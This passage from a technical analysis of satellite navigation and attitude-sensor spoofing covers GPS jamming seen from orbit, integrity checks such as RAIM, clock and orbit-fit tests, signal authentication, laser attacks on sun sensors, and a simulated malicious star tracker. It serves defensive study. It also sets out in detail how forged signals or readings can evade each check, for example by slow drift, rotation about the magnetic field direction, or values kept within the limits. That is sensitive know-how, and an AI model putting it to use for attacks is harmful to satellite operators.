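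These figures are almost certainly carrier-to-noise density, the ratio of a signal's power to the noise in one hertz of bandwidth, for which 40 is an ordinary value. Jamming lowers the ratio by adding noise, without weakening the GPS signal itself. Decibels are logarithmic, so a fall of 30 is a thousandfold drop in the ratio. A space receiver has trouble tracking below about 25, according to Bandagadde Umesha, Kraus and colleagues in *Navigating the Noise*. At 10, a receiver would normally have no usable GPS, and Xona's co-founder Kaz Gunning describes losing GPS when passing over these regions.

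Ground jammers can do this even though a satellite's GNSS antenna normally faces upwards. Bandagadde Umesha and colleagues simulated the effect on a satellite at 550 kilometres. An emitter with an effective power of 3.5 kilowatts lowered the ratio by about 1 decibel, and one of 3.5 megawatts lowered it by 25 decibels. Effective power includes the gain from focusing the transmitted signal, so the electrical power can be far lower. The interference was worst shortly before and after the satellite passed overhead, because the receiving antenna is least sensitive to signals from directly below.

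Pulsar-0 lost more than the simulated satellite did under the 3.5-megawatt emitter. Its antenna may be less shielded, it may have been in view of several jammers at once, or the interference may have copied the GPS code, which takes less power to do the same damage. *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring* (2020) describes a powerful source of this last kind in Syria. A receiver on the International Space Station recorded it from 2017, and researchers located it to within a kilometre.

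Xona is selling a stronger signal as a remedy for jamming, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and the decibel figures come from a press account of its data. But independent research supports the general finding. According to Inside GNSS, the Secure World Foundation's 2026 report on counterspace weapons cites Aerospace Corporation research that found jamming over Ukraine had left "a giant hole" in GPS coverage for small satellites in low orbit.

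All of this is jamming, not spoofing, but it could still help a spoofer. A receiver that has lost its signals must search for them again, and receivers are particularly vulnerable to code-copying interference when they start a search from scratch.

### Interference from above

An upward-facing antenna gives some protection against transmitters on the ground, but none against a transmitter in a higher orbit. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) traced one such source in *Chasing Lightning*. In data from 165 ground stations between January 2019 and early May 2026, they found 75 days with at least one wide-area burst of interference that lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 5 decibels or more at one or more stations. The bursts lasted less than 10 seconds. The largest drop was 10 decibels, at a station in Poland in 2025.

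Their detector compares each second's reading with readings a few seconds before and after, averages the dip over all the satellites a station is tracking, and flags the dip if it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that a quiet station would raise a false alarm once in 10,000 tests. With 165 stations testing every second, this still produces about one false alarm a minute across the network. The events were unmistakable because distant stations flagged the same moment. On 9 June 2021, 58 stations flagged a dip simultaneously, including stations in Finland, Italy and Greenland.

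No transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached them all. A solar radio burst could have, but the one in November 2025 affected several frequencies and lasted for hundreds of seconds. The short bursts also occurred mostly during working hours on working days, which suggests that people were involved.

The transmitting satellite had to be at least 1,212 kilometres up to be above the horizon at every affected station on 9 June 2021, and 201 catalogued satellites met this condition. Signal strength could not narrow the list to one because nobody knew the transmitter's power or where its antenna was pointing.

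The decisive evidence came on 11 February 2026, when receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim recorded the same burst for 2.3 seconds. The difference in arrival time between the two sites places the source on a curved surface in space, and the change in that difference as the satellite moves narrows the location further. The researchers made 40 such measurements over about two seconds and compared them with the public catalogue of orbits. Of the satellites above the horizon, only Cosmos 2546 fitted, with a scatter of 1.2 metres. One Starlink satellite also matched the timing, but it was over the Pacific, so its signal could not have reached Europe.

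Cosmos 2546 belongs to EKS, a Russian missile-warning constellation. It was launched in May 2020, so it cannot explain the 2019 bursts, and it was not over Europe during some of the later ones. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys attribute the whole series to the constellation because at least one EKS satellite was high in the sky at every affected station on all 75 days. This evidence is weaker than the recording, because early-warning satellites are meant to watch the northern hemisphere and one would often be high over Europe anyway. But UT Radionavigation Lab's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026), a note from the laboratory of two of the three researchers, adds that the Spanish company GMV corroborated the finding and US Air Force officials confirmed it.

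*Tests suggest Russian satellites can jam GPS on a continental scale*, a news report on the study, describes it as uncertain whether Russia is causing the interference on purpose. There is no sign that the interference produces false positions. All the measurements were made on the ground. A low-orbit receiver that normally gets 40 decibels would still have 30 after a drop of 10, which is probably enough to keep tracking. However, a stronger transmission from the same place would arrive from a direction in which the receiver's antenna has full sensitivity.

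### Has anyone spoofed a receiver in orbit?

There appears to be no public record of a spacecraft's receiver accepting forged signals in orbit. Kratos' *How an experimental GPS receiver is changing electronic warfare* reports that in April 2022 the experimental receiver on the space station recorded a signal from the eastern Mediterranean that had all the features needed to deceive a GPS receiver. UT Radionavigation Lab's *GPS spoofing affecting civil aviation* (2024) describes how researchers used data from low-orbit satellites to locate a spoofer near Tehran. Forged signals therefore do reach orbit, and receivers there can record them, but this does not show that a spacecraft has navigated by them.

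Clements, Ellis and colleagues also ran a test with the satellite company Spire Global, in which a ground station transmitted spoofing signals to a satellite. Since the aim was to locate the transmitter, they used a frequency outside the GNSS bands, which put no navigation receiver at risk.

*Spaceborne GPS Receiver Performance Testing* (2002), from the German space agency DLR, describes the normal laboratory test of a space receiver before launch, in which a simulator generates the signals the receiver would pick up in low orbit and the receiver computes an orbit from them. A space receiver therefore has no inherent way to distinguish artificial signals from real ones if the artificial signals are good enough.

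Cases may be missing partly because known spoofers target aircraft, ships and drones. A false signal designed to make receivers report a position at an airport differs greatly in timing and frequency from the genuine signals reaching a satellite moving at 7.6 kilometres a second. A receiver already tracking the genuine signals can therefore often keep tracking them. Operators may also have failed to recognise incidents or kept them private.

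### Integrity monitoring

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, uses spare satellites to check navigation signals against one another. Engineers developed it to protect aircraft from faulty navigation satellites, such as one with a bad clock. Four pseudoranges always fit some combination of position and time exactly, so an error can show up as a contradiction only when the receiver uses at least five satellites.

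Suppose that four satellites stand equally high in the north, south, east and west, and a fifth is overhead. If the receiver moves north, the northern pseudorange shrinks and the southern one grows by the same amount. Moving up shortens all four equally, and a fast clock lengthens all four equally. For any nearby position and any clock error, then, to within a few centimetres:

P(north) + P(south) = P(east) + P(west)

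The overhead satellite lets the receiver tell a change of height from a clock error. If a fault adds 100 metres to the northern signal, the measured distances to the northern and southern satellites add up to 100 metres more than those to the eastern and western ones, when the two sums should be equal. But an extra 100 metres in the southern signal, or a shortfall of 100 metres in the eastern or western one, would produce the same mismatch. With five satellites, the receiver can therefore detect that one signal is bad but cannot tell which.

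With a sixth satellite, the receiver can leave out each one in turn. If the satellites are well spread, the remaining five agree only when the faulty one is left out, so the receiver can exclude it. The receiver has to check whether the layout of the satellites allows a useful test, because some errors have no effect on the equation, such as an error in the overhead signal in the five-satellite example.

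A forger who supplies every signal can pass the test with any number of satellites. To move the apparent position 1 kilometre north when the four satellites are 30 degrees above the horizon, the forged signals shorten the northern pseudorange by 866 metres, lengthen the southern one by 866 metres and leave the other two alone. Both sides of the equation stay the same. More generally, for small changes, the pseudoranges follow

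y = Hx + e

where y lists the measurements, x is the change in position and clock error, H describes the directions to the satellites, and e is noise. A consistent forgery adds Hd to the measurements. The receiver then computes x + d instead of x, and the misfit is exactly what it was before.

RAIM can catch a partial forgery, depending on how many signals the attacker controls. The usual version assumes one fault at a time. If seven of ten signals agree on a false position, a method that looks for the largest consistent group will reject the three genuine ones. Clements, Ellis and colleagues argue that a receiver that uses several constellations can easily keep its position when an attacker forges only one of them. This seems a little optimistic. If GPS and Galileo give different positions, the receiver needs a third reference, as does software with two star trackers that disagree. The Aerospace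 Corporation recommends voting schemes that include backup sources, and advises against using GPS as the only source of time.

### The receiver's clock as a witness

The receiver's own clock provides a backup check for forged signals sent from the ground. A satellite at 500 kilometres approaches a ground transmitter near the horizon at about 7 kilometres per second, then recedes at the same speed on the far side. This motion shifts the frequency of all the forged signals together. The receiver treats any shift common to all signals as an error in its clock, so it would calculate a clock drift of about 23 microseconds per second at the start of the pass, and the same drift in the opposite direction less than 12 minutes later. The rate of an ordinary temperature-compensated crystal changes far less than that in the same time.

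Clements, Ellis and colleagues use this false clock drift to locate the spoofer. The spacecraft can also use the drift as a simple alarm, which is a form of dissimilar redundancy because it depends on the physics of a crystal. A targeted spoofer who knows the satellite's path can compensate for its motion and remove most of the drift. Even fresh public orbit catalogues are accurate only to about a kilometre, so an attacker who relied on them would probably still cause a visible jump at the start.

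### Does the movement fit an orbit?

Aircraft and ships can turn or speed up at any time, but a satellite with its thrusters off moves almost entirely under gravity. Software can therefore check the movement a receiver reports by calculating the force needed to produce it. The following figures are calculated and have not been tested in flight.

Suppose forged signals move the apparent position by 1 kilometre in 10 minutes, starting with no error in velocity. For steady acceleration from rest, the distance is half the acceleration multiplied by the time squared, so

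a = 2d / t² = 2,000 / 600² ≈ 0.0056 m/s²

Orbital motion changes this by less than a fifth over such a short time. The main unpredictable force at this height is air drag. For a satellite with 1 square metre of frontal area per 100 kilograms, a drag coefficient of 2.2 and an air density of 5 × 10⁻¹³ kilograms per cubic metre, drag causes a deceleration of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ m/s². The density varies at least tenfold with solar activity, but the false movement would still need a force thousands of times larger than drag.

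An attacker could avoid the acceleration by changing the reported velocity by about 1.7 metres per second in a single step and letting the position drift. The receiver that Bandagadde Umesha and colleagues describe for their satellite measures velocity with a standard error below 0.2 metres per second, so the jump would be noticeable immediately.

A slower shift is much harder to detect. The table gives the steady push along the orbit that would move a satellite 1 kilometre in various lengths of time. The figures after the first row account for orbital motion, which over several orbits makes the same push move the satellite about three times as far.

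| Time taken to shift by 1 km | Acceleration implied | Compared with drag in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.0056 m/s² | About 17,000 times |
| 1 hour | 0.00007 m/s² | About 220 times |
| 6 hours | 0.0000014 m/s² | 4 to 5 times |
| 24 hours | 0.00000009 m/s² | Less than a third |

The test cannot identify false signals at the bottom of the table, because a 30% error in the air-density forecast would produce the same shift. Solar activity causes errors of that size.

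A single ground transmitter cannot sustain a slow falsification for a day, because a satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres is in view for less than 12 minutes and then receives the genuine signals again. To continue the attack, an attacker would need a chain of transmitters around the world, a transmitter in orbit or malicious code in the receiver. Malicious code may be the most realistic option because it needs no radio signal.

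The check is weakest along the orbit, because small changes there grow on their own. A satellite that slows by about 6 centimetres per second settles into an orbit roughly 100 metres lower on average and gets another 1 kilometre ahead of its original schedule on every revolution. One velocity reading cannot reveal so small a change, and a filter that averages many readings may accept the new orbit. Software could still check whether the change has a natural cause. Drag in the example would take about two days to slow the satellite by 6 centimetres per second, so the same loss within an hour has no natural explanation.

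Thruster firings complicate this test. A 1-newton thruster accelerates a 200-kilogram satellite by 0.005 m/s², almost exactly the acceleration that revealed the fast forgery. If the software switches the test off during a manoeuvre, a spoofer can attack during that time without triggering it. The software can instead add the expected thrust to its motion model, but real thrusters never deliver exactly the commanded thrust. A 5% thrust error over 10 minutes moves the satellite 45 metres from its predicted position, so the test must allow for at least that much. An accelerometer that can measure half a thousandth of the Earth's surface gravity would help, because it would register a real firing but not a forged one. Electric thrusters are harder to account for because they produce far less thrust and fire for hours.

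When the test rejects the signals, the craft can navigate for a while without them. Clements, Ellis and colleagues note that an orbit model is accurate enough to bridge short outages. A satellite takes about a quarter of an hour to cross even the wide region that Pulsar-0 mapped. If its velocity estimate was accurate to 1 centimetre a second beforehand, the crossing adds less than 10 metres of position error, which is within the tolerance that Joanneum Research gives for attitude and orbit control. *Navigating the Noise* also feeds the predicted motion back into the receiver, which helps it to keep tracking through noise. In the simulation, this kept the position accurate to within tenths of a metre under heavy jamming. The prediction must predate any spoofing, as a backup ephemeris does. If the doubt lasts, ground tracking provides a check that the forged signals cannot affect.

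### Signal authentication

Cryptography can make forgery harder. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational since July 2025, is free to anyone with a suitable receiver. Galileo satellites use a secret key to compute short tags, attach them to the navigation message, and reveal the key about half a minute later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain it already trusts and that it reproduces the tag. A forger who gets the key from the broadcast has it too late to make a convincing tag. The receiver needs its own estimate of the time, accurate to within a fraction of a minute, or it might accept an old tag whose key is already public.

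OSNMA authenticates the contents of Galileo's navigation messages but not the signals' arrival times, which receivers use to calculate position. An attacker can therefore receive genuine signals and retransmit them after a delay, and every authentication tag will still be valid. Each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to a pseudorange.

Xona's planned Pulsar service authenticates the ranging signal as well. Perkins, Xona's head of engineering, says in the post *Seeing Is Believing* that every Pulsar-0 broadcast now includes a cryptographic watermark, which receivers can use to verify that a signal came from a satellite. Ordinary civilian GPS signals have no authentication. Pulsar is not yet an alternative, though, as Xona planned to launch six satellites in October 2026 and begin basic service in early 2027. Spacecraft may benefit less than ground users, because navigation satellites in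 low orbit transmit downwards, and a craft at the same height or higher would mostly be outside their beams.

A watermark makes a signal much harder to invent, but a recording of a watermarked signal contains the genuine watermark, so detecting delayed rebroadcast depends more on the other checks. If an attacker records all the signals with one antenna on the ground and retransmits them together, the receiver computes the position of that antenna. The satellite would appear to drop 500 kilometres instantly, and the orbit model would reject the position at once. Separate delays for each signal could produce a more believable position, but a retransmitted signal always arrives later than the original. A clock that is stable to one part in a billion drifts by only a microsecond in 17 minutes, so it would reveal a sudden delay of 10 microseconds. A delay of a few nanoseconds, however, would pass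 as noise and move each pseudorange by about a metre.

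## Light aimed at a sun sensor, and the check against the magnetic field

A sun sensor responds to bright light whether it comes from the Sun or a laser, so someone with a strong enough laser could in principle change the Sun direction that a satellite measures. There appears to be no public record of this happening in orbit. Low-cost satellites often check attitude by comparing the directions of the Sun and the Earth's magnetic field. This comparison catches only some false Sun directions, and simple geometry determines which.

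### The case for taking injected light seriously

Physical signal injection means using light, sound or radio energy to change a sensor's output. Cyr, Long and colleagues combine two lines of research on it in *Space System Threat Models Must Account for Satellite Sensor Spoofing*. Aerospace engineers have found that lasers can jam or damage optical sensors on satellites. Security researchers have gone further with sensors on the ground and controlled their output, using lasers to insert spoken commands into microphones, electromagnetic interference to alter temperature readings in vaccine monitors, and sound to falsify the readings of accelerometers and gyroscopes.

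Small satellites use similar commercial chips. They also fly lower than many older satellites, so more of a beam's power can reach them. Cyr and colleagues therefore want satellite threat models to include such attacks. They expect an attack on a light sensor to require moderate sophistication, and an attack on a star tracker or gyroscope to require more.

All the evidence for spoofing comes from the ground, at ranges below 100 metres. The evidence at longer range concerns jamming and damage. One study cited by Cyr and colleagues found, by theory and experiment, that an 8-kilowatt laser could jam the MSTI-3 satellite's detectors from 5 kilometres away. They also cite a 2006 news report that a Chinese laser test had illuminated an American spacecraft, but illuminating a spacecraft falls far short of controlling its sensor readings. *Spacecraft Jamming* (2022), an entry in the European Space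 Agency's catalogue of threats, describes lasers that blind or damage optical sensors and warns that preventive measures do little against them.

### How a sun sensor turns light into a direction

A simple analog sun sensor has several light-sensitive cells that face different ways. Each cell's current is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the direction the cell faces. A cell facing the Sun gives its full current, and one turned 60 degrees away gives half. Software calculates the Sun's direction from the ratios between the currents.

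A laser adds its own current to every cell it reaches. If the cells respond equally to both lights, the software gets the sum of two arrows, one pointing to the Sun and one to the laser, each as long as its source is bright. The measured direction shifts towards the laser by an angle δ, where

tan δ = k sin θ / (1 + k cos θ)

Here k is the laser's brightness at the sensor as a fraction of sunlight, and θ is the angle between the laser and the Sun. For a laser at right angles to the Sun, a brightness of 10% of sunlight shifts the reading by 6 degrees, 36% by 20 degrees, and 100% by 45 degrees.

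Digital sensors work more like a pinhole camera. Sunlight passes through a small hole and makes a spot on an array of pixels, as described in *Sun sensor calibration algorithms*, a survey of 128 studies by Herman, Pinon Fischer and Mavris (2025). If the hole is 2 millimetres above the array, sunlight arriving 20 degrees off centre puts the spot 0.73 millimetres from the middle. A laser from another direction would make a second spot. Software that averages the light over the whole array would report a direction between the Sun and the laser, while software that looks for separate spots could detect both.

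Engineers already use lasers to calibrate both analog and digital sun sensors. In the dataset *Analog and digital sun sensor laser test measurements* (2024), each sensor reports the laser's spot as a position and a direction, as it would for the Sun. But Herman and colleagues found few studies of deliberate laser attacks on digital sensors.

The closest test of an attack used an analog sensor. For his doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Laser Signal Injection*, Cyr (2023) tested a sun sensor from the University of Michigan's small-satellite programme, with three photodiodes tilted slightly away from one another. He used a powerful flashlight to simulate the Sun and added blue, green or red laser light from 10 degrees to one side. Green light had by far the strongest effect, but it still had to be bright to change the output substantially. Cyr concluded that an attack on a sensor in full sunlight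 would need irradiance (light power per unit area) comparable to the Sun's.

He reports changes in the photodiodes' voltages, not errors in the computed Sun direction. The error would have been small anyway, because the laser was only 10 degrees from the flashlight. By the formula above, a laser as bright as the flashlight would have shifted the computed direction by 5 degrees.

### Matching sunlight from a distance

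Herman and colleagues give this irradiance requirement as the main obstacle to attacking a sun sensor from a long distance. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. A laser beam that is 10 metres across when it reaches the satellite would need about 107 kilowatts to match that, even with no losses on the way. This is roughly the power of the 100-kilowatt laser weapon that Cyr and colleagues mention.

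A narrower beam would need less power but would be harder to keep on a satellite moving at 7.6 kilometres a second. Air also scatters and absorbs the light, and turbulence makes the beam wander and flicker. The attacker would have to control the brightness despite this, because the false direction changes with it. At long range, doubling the distance cuts the irradiance to a quarter, so the same beam would be about 5,000 times weaker at a geostationary satellite than at one 500 kilometres up.

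A ground laser also cannot reach a sensor on the side of the satellite facing away from the Earth. A laser on another satellite could, and its beam would avoid the atmosphere, but it would have much less power available. On this evidence, laser spoofing of a sunlit sun sensor looks possible but difficult, and malicious code that alters the sensor's output would probably be easier. The cross-check below applies to both attacks because it tests only the reported direction.

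### An angle that does not depend on attitude

Markley explains in *Statistical Attitude Determination*, a NASA review, that a spacecraft needs at least two measured directions to determine its attitude. The Sun and the magnetic field are a common pair for coarse measurements. Each direction supplies two numbers, and attitude has only three unknowns, so the fourth number makes a check possible.

That extra number is the angle between the two directions. Turning the spacecraft changes where the Sun and the field lie relative to its body, but not the angle between them. If s and m are arrows of length 1 pointing towards the Sun and along the field, the angle α follows from

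cos α = s · m

The software calculates α once from the sensors and once from reference models, which need only the time and the spacecraft's position. A false GNSS position has little effect on this check, because in a simple model of the Earth's field, a position error of 1 kilometre changes the field's direction by less than 0.03 degrees.

The limit on the mismatch depends on how accurate the sensors are in practice. Sakamoto (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Evaluation of Attitude Sensor Characteristics Using Microsatellite Flight Data*, used measurements from RISING-4, a 50-centimetre Japanese satellite that flew from 2021 to 2023. Its sun sensors were small solar cells on its six sides. The typical error was about 3.4 degrees for both the Sun direction and the field direction.

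Only the part of each error along the line between the two directions changes the angle. If the errors are independent and equally likely in every direction, the typical mismatch is also about 3.4 degrees. A limit of 10 degrees would then flag about three in a thousand comparisons made when no sensor is being spoofed. A better sun sensor would not help much, because the magnetometer alone would still cause a typical mismatch of 2.4 degrees.

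Suppose the true angle is 70 degrees.

| What happens to the reported Sun | Measured angle | Mismatch | 10-degree limit | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 20° straight towards the field direction | 50° | 20° | Alarm | 0° to 20° |
| Moves 8° straight towards the field direction | 62° | 8° | No alarm | 0° to 8° |
| Rotates 30° about the field direction | 70° | 0° | No alarm | 30° |
| Rotates 90° about the field direction | 70° | 0° | No alarm | 90° |

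The check cannot detect a false Sun that is rotated about the magnetic field direction. The false Sun stays 70 degrees from the field, so the two readings agree, but the attitude calculated from them is wrong by 30 or 90 degrees. A tighter limit or a more accurate sensor cannot reveal this error from these two directions at a single moment.

The ranges in the last column depend on which sensor the software relies on more. TRIAD, a widely used method, fits one direction exactly and uses the other only to find the rotation about it. If TRIAD fits the magnetic field exactly, shifting the measured Sun direction straight towards the field causes no attitude error. The check then raises an alarm about this harmless shift but misses one that turns the Sun direction about the field, which does cause an attitude error.

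More advanced methods have the same blind direction. Markley describes a standard approach that finds the attitude with the smallest weighted misfit across all the measured directions. For two directions and a small mismatch Δ, twice the smallest misfit works out as

Δ² / (σₛ² + σₘ²)

where σₛ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the Sun and field errors along one axis. This is the normalised innovation squared from the first section with a single component. It depends only on the angle mismatch, so testing the misfit adds no information.

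Falsifications that are only partly in the blind direction can also pass the check. If the reported Sun moves 20 degrees in a random direction, it has about a one in three chance of staying within the 10-degree limit. The resulting attitude error also depends on the true angle between the Sun and the field. To cause a 30-degree error, the reported Sun has to move 28 degrees across the sky when that angle is 70 degrees, but only 10 degrees when it is 20 degrees.

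An attacker with a laser has less control over the false reading than malicious code would. The laser pulls the measured Sun direction towards itself, so the error falls in the check's blind direction only when the Sun, the magnetic field and the laser happen to be suitably arranged. Shifting the measured direction by 28 degrees would also take a beam about half as bright as sunlight, even from the most favourable angle.

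### Gyroscopes and the turning field

A gyroscope can expose a sudden rotation of the reported Sun, because it measures no matching turn of the spacecraft. A slower change is harder to catch. A ground laser has less than 12 minutes per pass, so a 30-degree shift would have to average at least 0.04 degrees a second. A good gyroscope could easily rule out a turn at that rate, but a cheap one with an error of the same size could not, and a Kalman filter might treat the discrepancy as gyroscope bias.

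Gyroscopes also let software compare measurements made at different times. In a polar orbit at 500 kilometres, the direction of the Earth's field turns by roughly 30 to 60 degrees in five minutes. Suppose a false Sun has caused a 30-degree attitude error about the original field direction, and the gyroscopes carry that error forward. Five minutes later, the field direction predicted by the software will differ from the magnetometer's measurement by about 15 to 25 degrees, enough to trigger the alarm.

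An attacker could keep adjusting the false Sun to agree with the magnetic field. But the false attitude would then have to turn by about 3 to 6 degrees a minute, as calculated for a simplified field, and accurate gyroscopes would show that the spacecraft was not turning that way. The check works poorly in an orbit near the equator, where the field's direction changes much less.

RISING-4's flight showed that good gyroscopes can maintain an attitude estimate for several minutes. Its star sensors often stopped working in stray light, so it relied on a fibre-optic gyroscope for most of each observation. Sakamoto reports that an observation could succeed even if the star sensors had measured the attitude for only one second.

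Sakamoto also trained a neural network on four observation passes to estimate attitude from the cruder sensors, then tested it on a fifth. The network's error was 3.0 degrees with Sun and magnetic data, compared with about 7 degrees for TRIAD across all five passes. With magnetic and gyroscope data but no Sun data, the network's error was 2.1 degrees, so the magnetometer and gyroscope look like a useful independent check on the sun sensor.

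But the network also achieved 7.1 degrees from the gyroscope alone, although rotation rates determine attitude only from a known starting point. Sakamoto explains that the five passes involved similar manoeuvres and that the network had learned the pattern. It could therefore give a plausible attitude on a routine pass even when the sensor data did not contain enough information to determine one, so its agreement with a sun sensor would be weak evidence that the sun sensor was right.

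### Solar panels, stray light and the Earth's shadow

Current from the solar panels gives a rough second measurement of the Sun's direction. If a panel directly facing the Sun turns 30 degrees away, its current falls by 13%. A 10-degree turn reduces it by only 1.5%, which could easily go unnoticed among changes caused by temperature and electrical load. A panel that starts 60 degrees from the Sun is more sensitive, because turning another 10 degrees away cuts its current by about a third. Like a sun sensor, the panels cannot detect a turn about the line to the Sun.

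The panels can also help detect the laser itself. The beam will probably have spread over the whole craft by the time it reaches a satellite, so Cyr suggests looking for a sudden rise in light on the solar cells and other sun sensors. This could distinguish an attack from a broken sensor, which operators might otherwise blame for the false reading.

Reflected sunlight makes that test less certain, because the Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. A laser that adds a similar amount of light from below might look like a bright cloud. Herman and colleagues suggest filtering by colour as one defence. A laser usually emits a narrow range of colours, so two cells with different filters could distinguish it from sunlight or a cloud.

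In the Earth's shadow, which lasts up to 36 minutes per orbit at 500 kilometres, the spacecraft loses both the Sun direction and the panel current, so it can no longer make the angle check. A magnetometer reading alone cannot show rotation about the field direction. A gyroscope with an error of 0.3 degrees an hour would drift by only 0.2 degrees in 36 minutes, but one with an uncorrected error of 0.04 degrees a second would drift by 86 degrees unless changes in the field direction were used to correct it. Markley notes that a filter can determine attitude from a magnetometer alone by combining readings over time.

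Sakamoto's network had an error of 4.2 degrees without Sun or gyroscope data. He presents this as promising for use in shadow, but all five passes took place in daylight, so he has not tested it there.

A false Sun is easier to create when the spacecraft is in shadow, because the laser does not have to compete with sunlight, but it should also be easier to reject. *Implementation and Analysis of Different Geomagnetic Field Models for Attitude Determination* (2025) describes a standard calculation that predicts when a spacecraft is in shadow from its position and the Sun's. If the sun sensor reports a direction then, the software can discard it without knowing the spacecraft's attitude.

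The same is true of the angle check in sunlight, which makes it useful in safe mode. When a spacecraft no longer knows its attitude, the control system may steer directly by the sun sensor, as *The vectorial photoelectric effect under solar irradiance* (2014) explains, and a false reading could turn the solar panels away from the Sun. A magnetometer, a clock and a recent orbit prediction are enough to run the check.

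## One compromised star tracker among three

Checking the Sun against the magnetic field can reveal only large attitude errors. A spacecraft can get more precision by combining readings from several star trackers. This works well when one tracker breaks, but an attacker who has installed malicious firmware on a tracker can choose its errors. McAmis, Willison and colleagues (2026), in *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma*, simulated such a tracker at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. When one tracker in three sent false attitudes, the satellite never completed its turn. They conclude that limits tight enough to stop an attack also shut off trackers that are working and reporting what they measure. The results support this for the limits they tested, but a different way of combining the three readings would probably have stopped the false-data attack.

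In the main scenario, the tracker arrives from its supplier with malicious code already installed. It still photographs the stars and computes the true attitude, so its firmware can base each false reading on the correct one. The tests also covered a satellite with only one tracker, a realistic case because, as *Silent Subversion* notes, many small satellites have no spare.

### The simulated satellite

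The flight software was core Flight System (cFS), a NASA framework in which separate applications exchange messages over a shared software bus. NASA lists flagship missions, crewed spacecraft and very small satellites among the users of cFS. The free version is a starting point, and each mission must choose its own applications and verify the result. A weakness in the standard setup may therefore be absent from some spacecraft that fly cFS.

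McAmis and colleagues connected cFS to Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator from the University of Colorado. Basilisk's star tracker module takes the true simulated attitude and adds noise and a time stamp, as Alcorn explains in *Star Tracker* (2016). The flight software used these readings to calculate commands for the reaction wheels, and Basilisk calculated how the satellite moved in response. This loop ran once a second, entirely in software on a Linux computer.

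Each test asked the satellite to turn to a new attitude, which works out as 106 degrees from its starting attitude. The attack began after a delay. If the satellite had not reached its target within 120 seconds, the test ended as a failure. The researchers repeated each setting five times and averaged a score for accumulated attitude error:

A = ∫ θ(t) dt

Here θ is the angle between the actual and target attitudes in radians, and the sum runs from the start of the attack to the end of the test. A satellite that stayed 90 degrees off target for the full 120 seconds would score 188. Without spoofing, the score was about 5.13 with either one tracker or three.

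The turn would be too fast for many star trackers to follow. The satellite normally settled within 30 seconds, so it averaged at least 3.5 degrees a second, and a common limit for trackers is 2 to 3. A real satellite would normally use gyroscopes during such a turn, but the paper mentions none in the control loop. Without them, the simulated satellite had nothing to rely on when the software shut off its trackers.

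### Limits that an honest tracker can pass

cFS includes an optional application for detecting faults, the limit checker. NASA's *core Flight System (cFS) Limit Checker (LC)* describes how it compares telemetry values with preset thresholds and can start a stored series of commands when a value crosses one. The rules have two parts, according to NOS3's *Scenario*, a tutorial for a NASA small-satellite simulator. A watchpoint tests one value against a fixed number, for example whether a temperature is above 50 degrees. An actionpoint combines several watchpoints once a second, using "and" and "or", and triggers the response.

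In the tutorial, the spacecraft reboots into safe mode if an instrument reports a fault during science mode. The software leaves that rule disabled after the reboot, because an instrument that was still faulty could otherwise cause repeated reboots.

A standard watchpoint can check that a star tracker's values are in range, but it cannot compare one reading with the next. McAmis and colleagues wrote custom functions to do this. A star tracker reports attitude as a quaternion, a set of four numbers between −1 and 1 whose squares add up to 1. The functions raised an alarm if these numbers changed by less than a lower limit between readings, to catch a frozen tracker, or by more than an upper limit, to catch sudden jumps. After a set number of consecutive alarms, the software turned the tracker off.

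The researchers first looked for limits that an uncompromised tracker could pass. With an upper limit of 0.001 and only two alarms allowed, the software turned off an uncompromised tracker during the turn and the score rose to 169. Allowing four alarms still failed, with a score of 118, but allowing six gave the normal score of 5.13. Setting the lower limit too high caused the same failures. The researchers recommended an upper limit of at least 0.1, a lower limit of about 0.001 or less, and at least six alarms before a response.

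Having three trackers did not help when the limits were too tight. The scores were again about 118 and 169. All three measured the same turn, so they almost certainly crossed the same limit together and the software turned them all off, a common-mode failure caused by the protection itself.

The recommended lower limit would also cause problems outside this test, which ended as soon as the satellite reached its target. A satellite that holds a telescope steady may hardly turn for hours. With a tracker accurate to 8 arcseconds, noise would change each number by only about 0.00003 between readings, so a check with a lower limit of 0.001 would classify the tracker as frozen and turn it off within seconds. McAmis and colleagues acknowledge that a real mission would probably need looser limits than theirs, which would make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

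### False values between the limits

In the false-data attack, the malicious tracker changed each of its four numbers by an amount halfway between the lower and upper limits. Each number began to decrease when it reached 1 and to increase when it reached −1.

With limits of 0.001 and 0.1, for example, the numbers changed by about 0.05 every second, which was too much to be flagged as a frozen tracker and too little to be flagged as a sudden jump. The numbers also stayed between −1 and 1, so no reading raised an alarm, and the number of alarms the software allowed made no difference. But a change of 0.05 in even one of the numbers means an attitude change of at least 5.7 degrees. Because the limits restricted only how fast the reported attitude could change, it could move a very long way from the truth in half a minute.

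The table gives the accumulated attitude error. In the late-data attack, which is described below, the readings were correct but arrived in bunches.

| Test | One tracker | Three trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest readings, suitable limits | 5.13 | 5.13 |
| Honest readings, limits too tight | 118 or 169 | 118 or 169 |
| False values between the limits | 161 to 230 | 74 to 157 |
| Readings in bunches of two, tracker left on | 5.65 | 5.17 |
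| Readings in bunches of three, tracker left on | 38.6 | 5.20 |
| Bunched readings, tracker turned off | 175 to 192 | 5.18 to 5.24 |

A score of 230 over 120 seconds means an average error of about 110 degrees. A satellite pointing in a random direction would average about 126 degrees, so the attack left very little control. The best score with three trackers, 74, still means an average error of about 35 degrees.

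Tighter limits forced the false values to change more slowly, but the manoeuvre still failed. With limits of 0.00001 and 0.0001, the false attitude could move by no more than about 1.5 degrees in the whole test, yet the satellite with one tracker still scored 161. An almost constant reading is enough to make a turn fail, because the controller keeps correcting an error that never appears to shrink.

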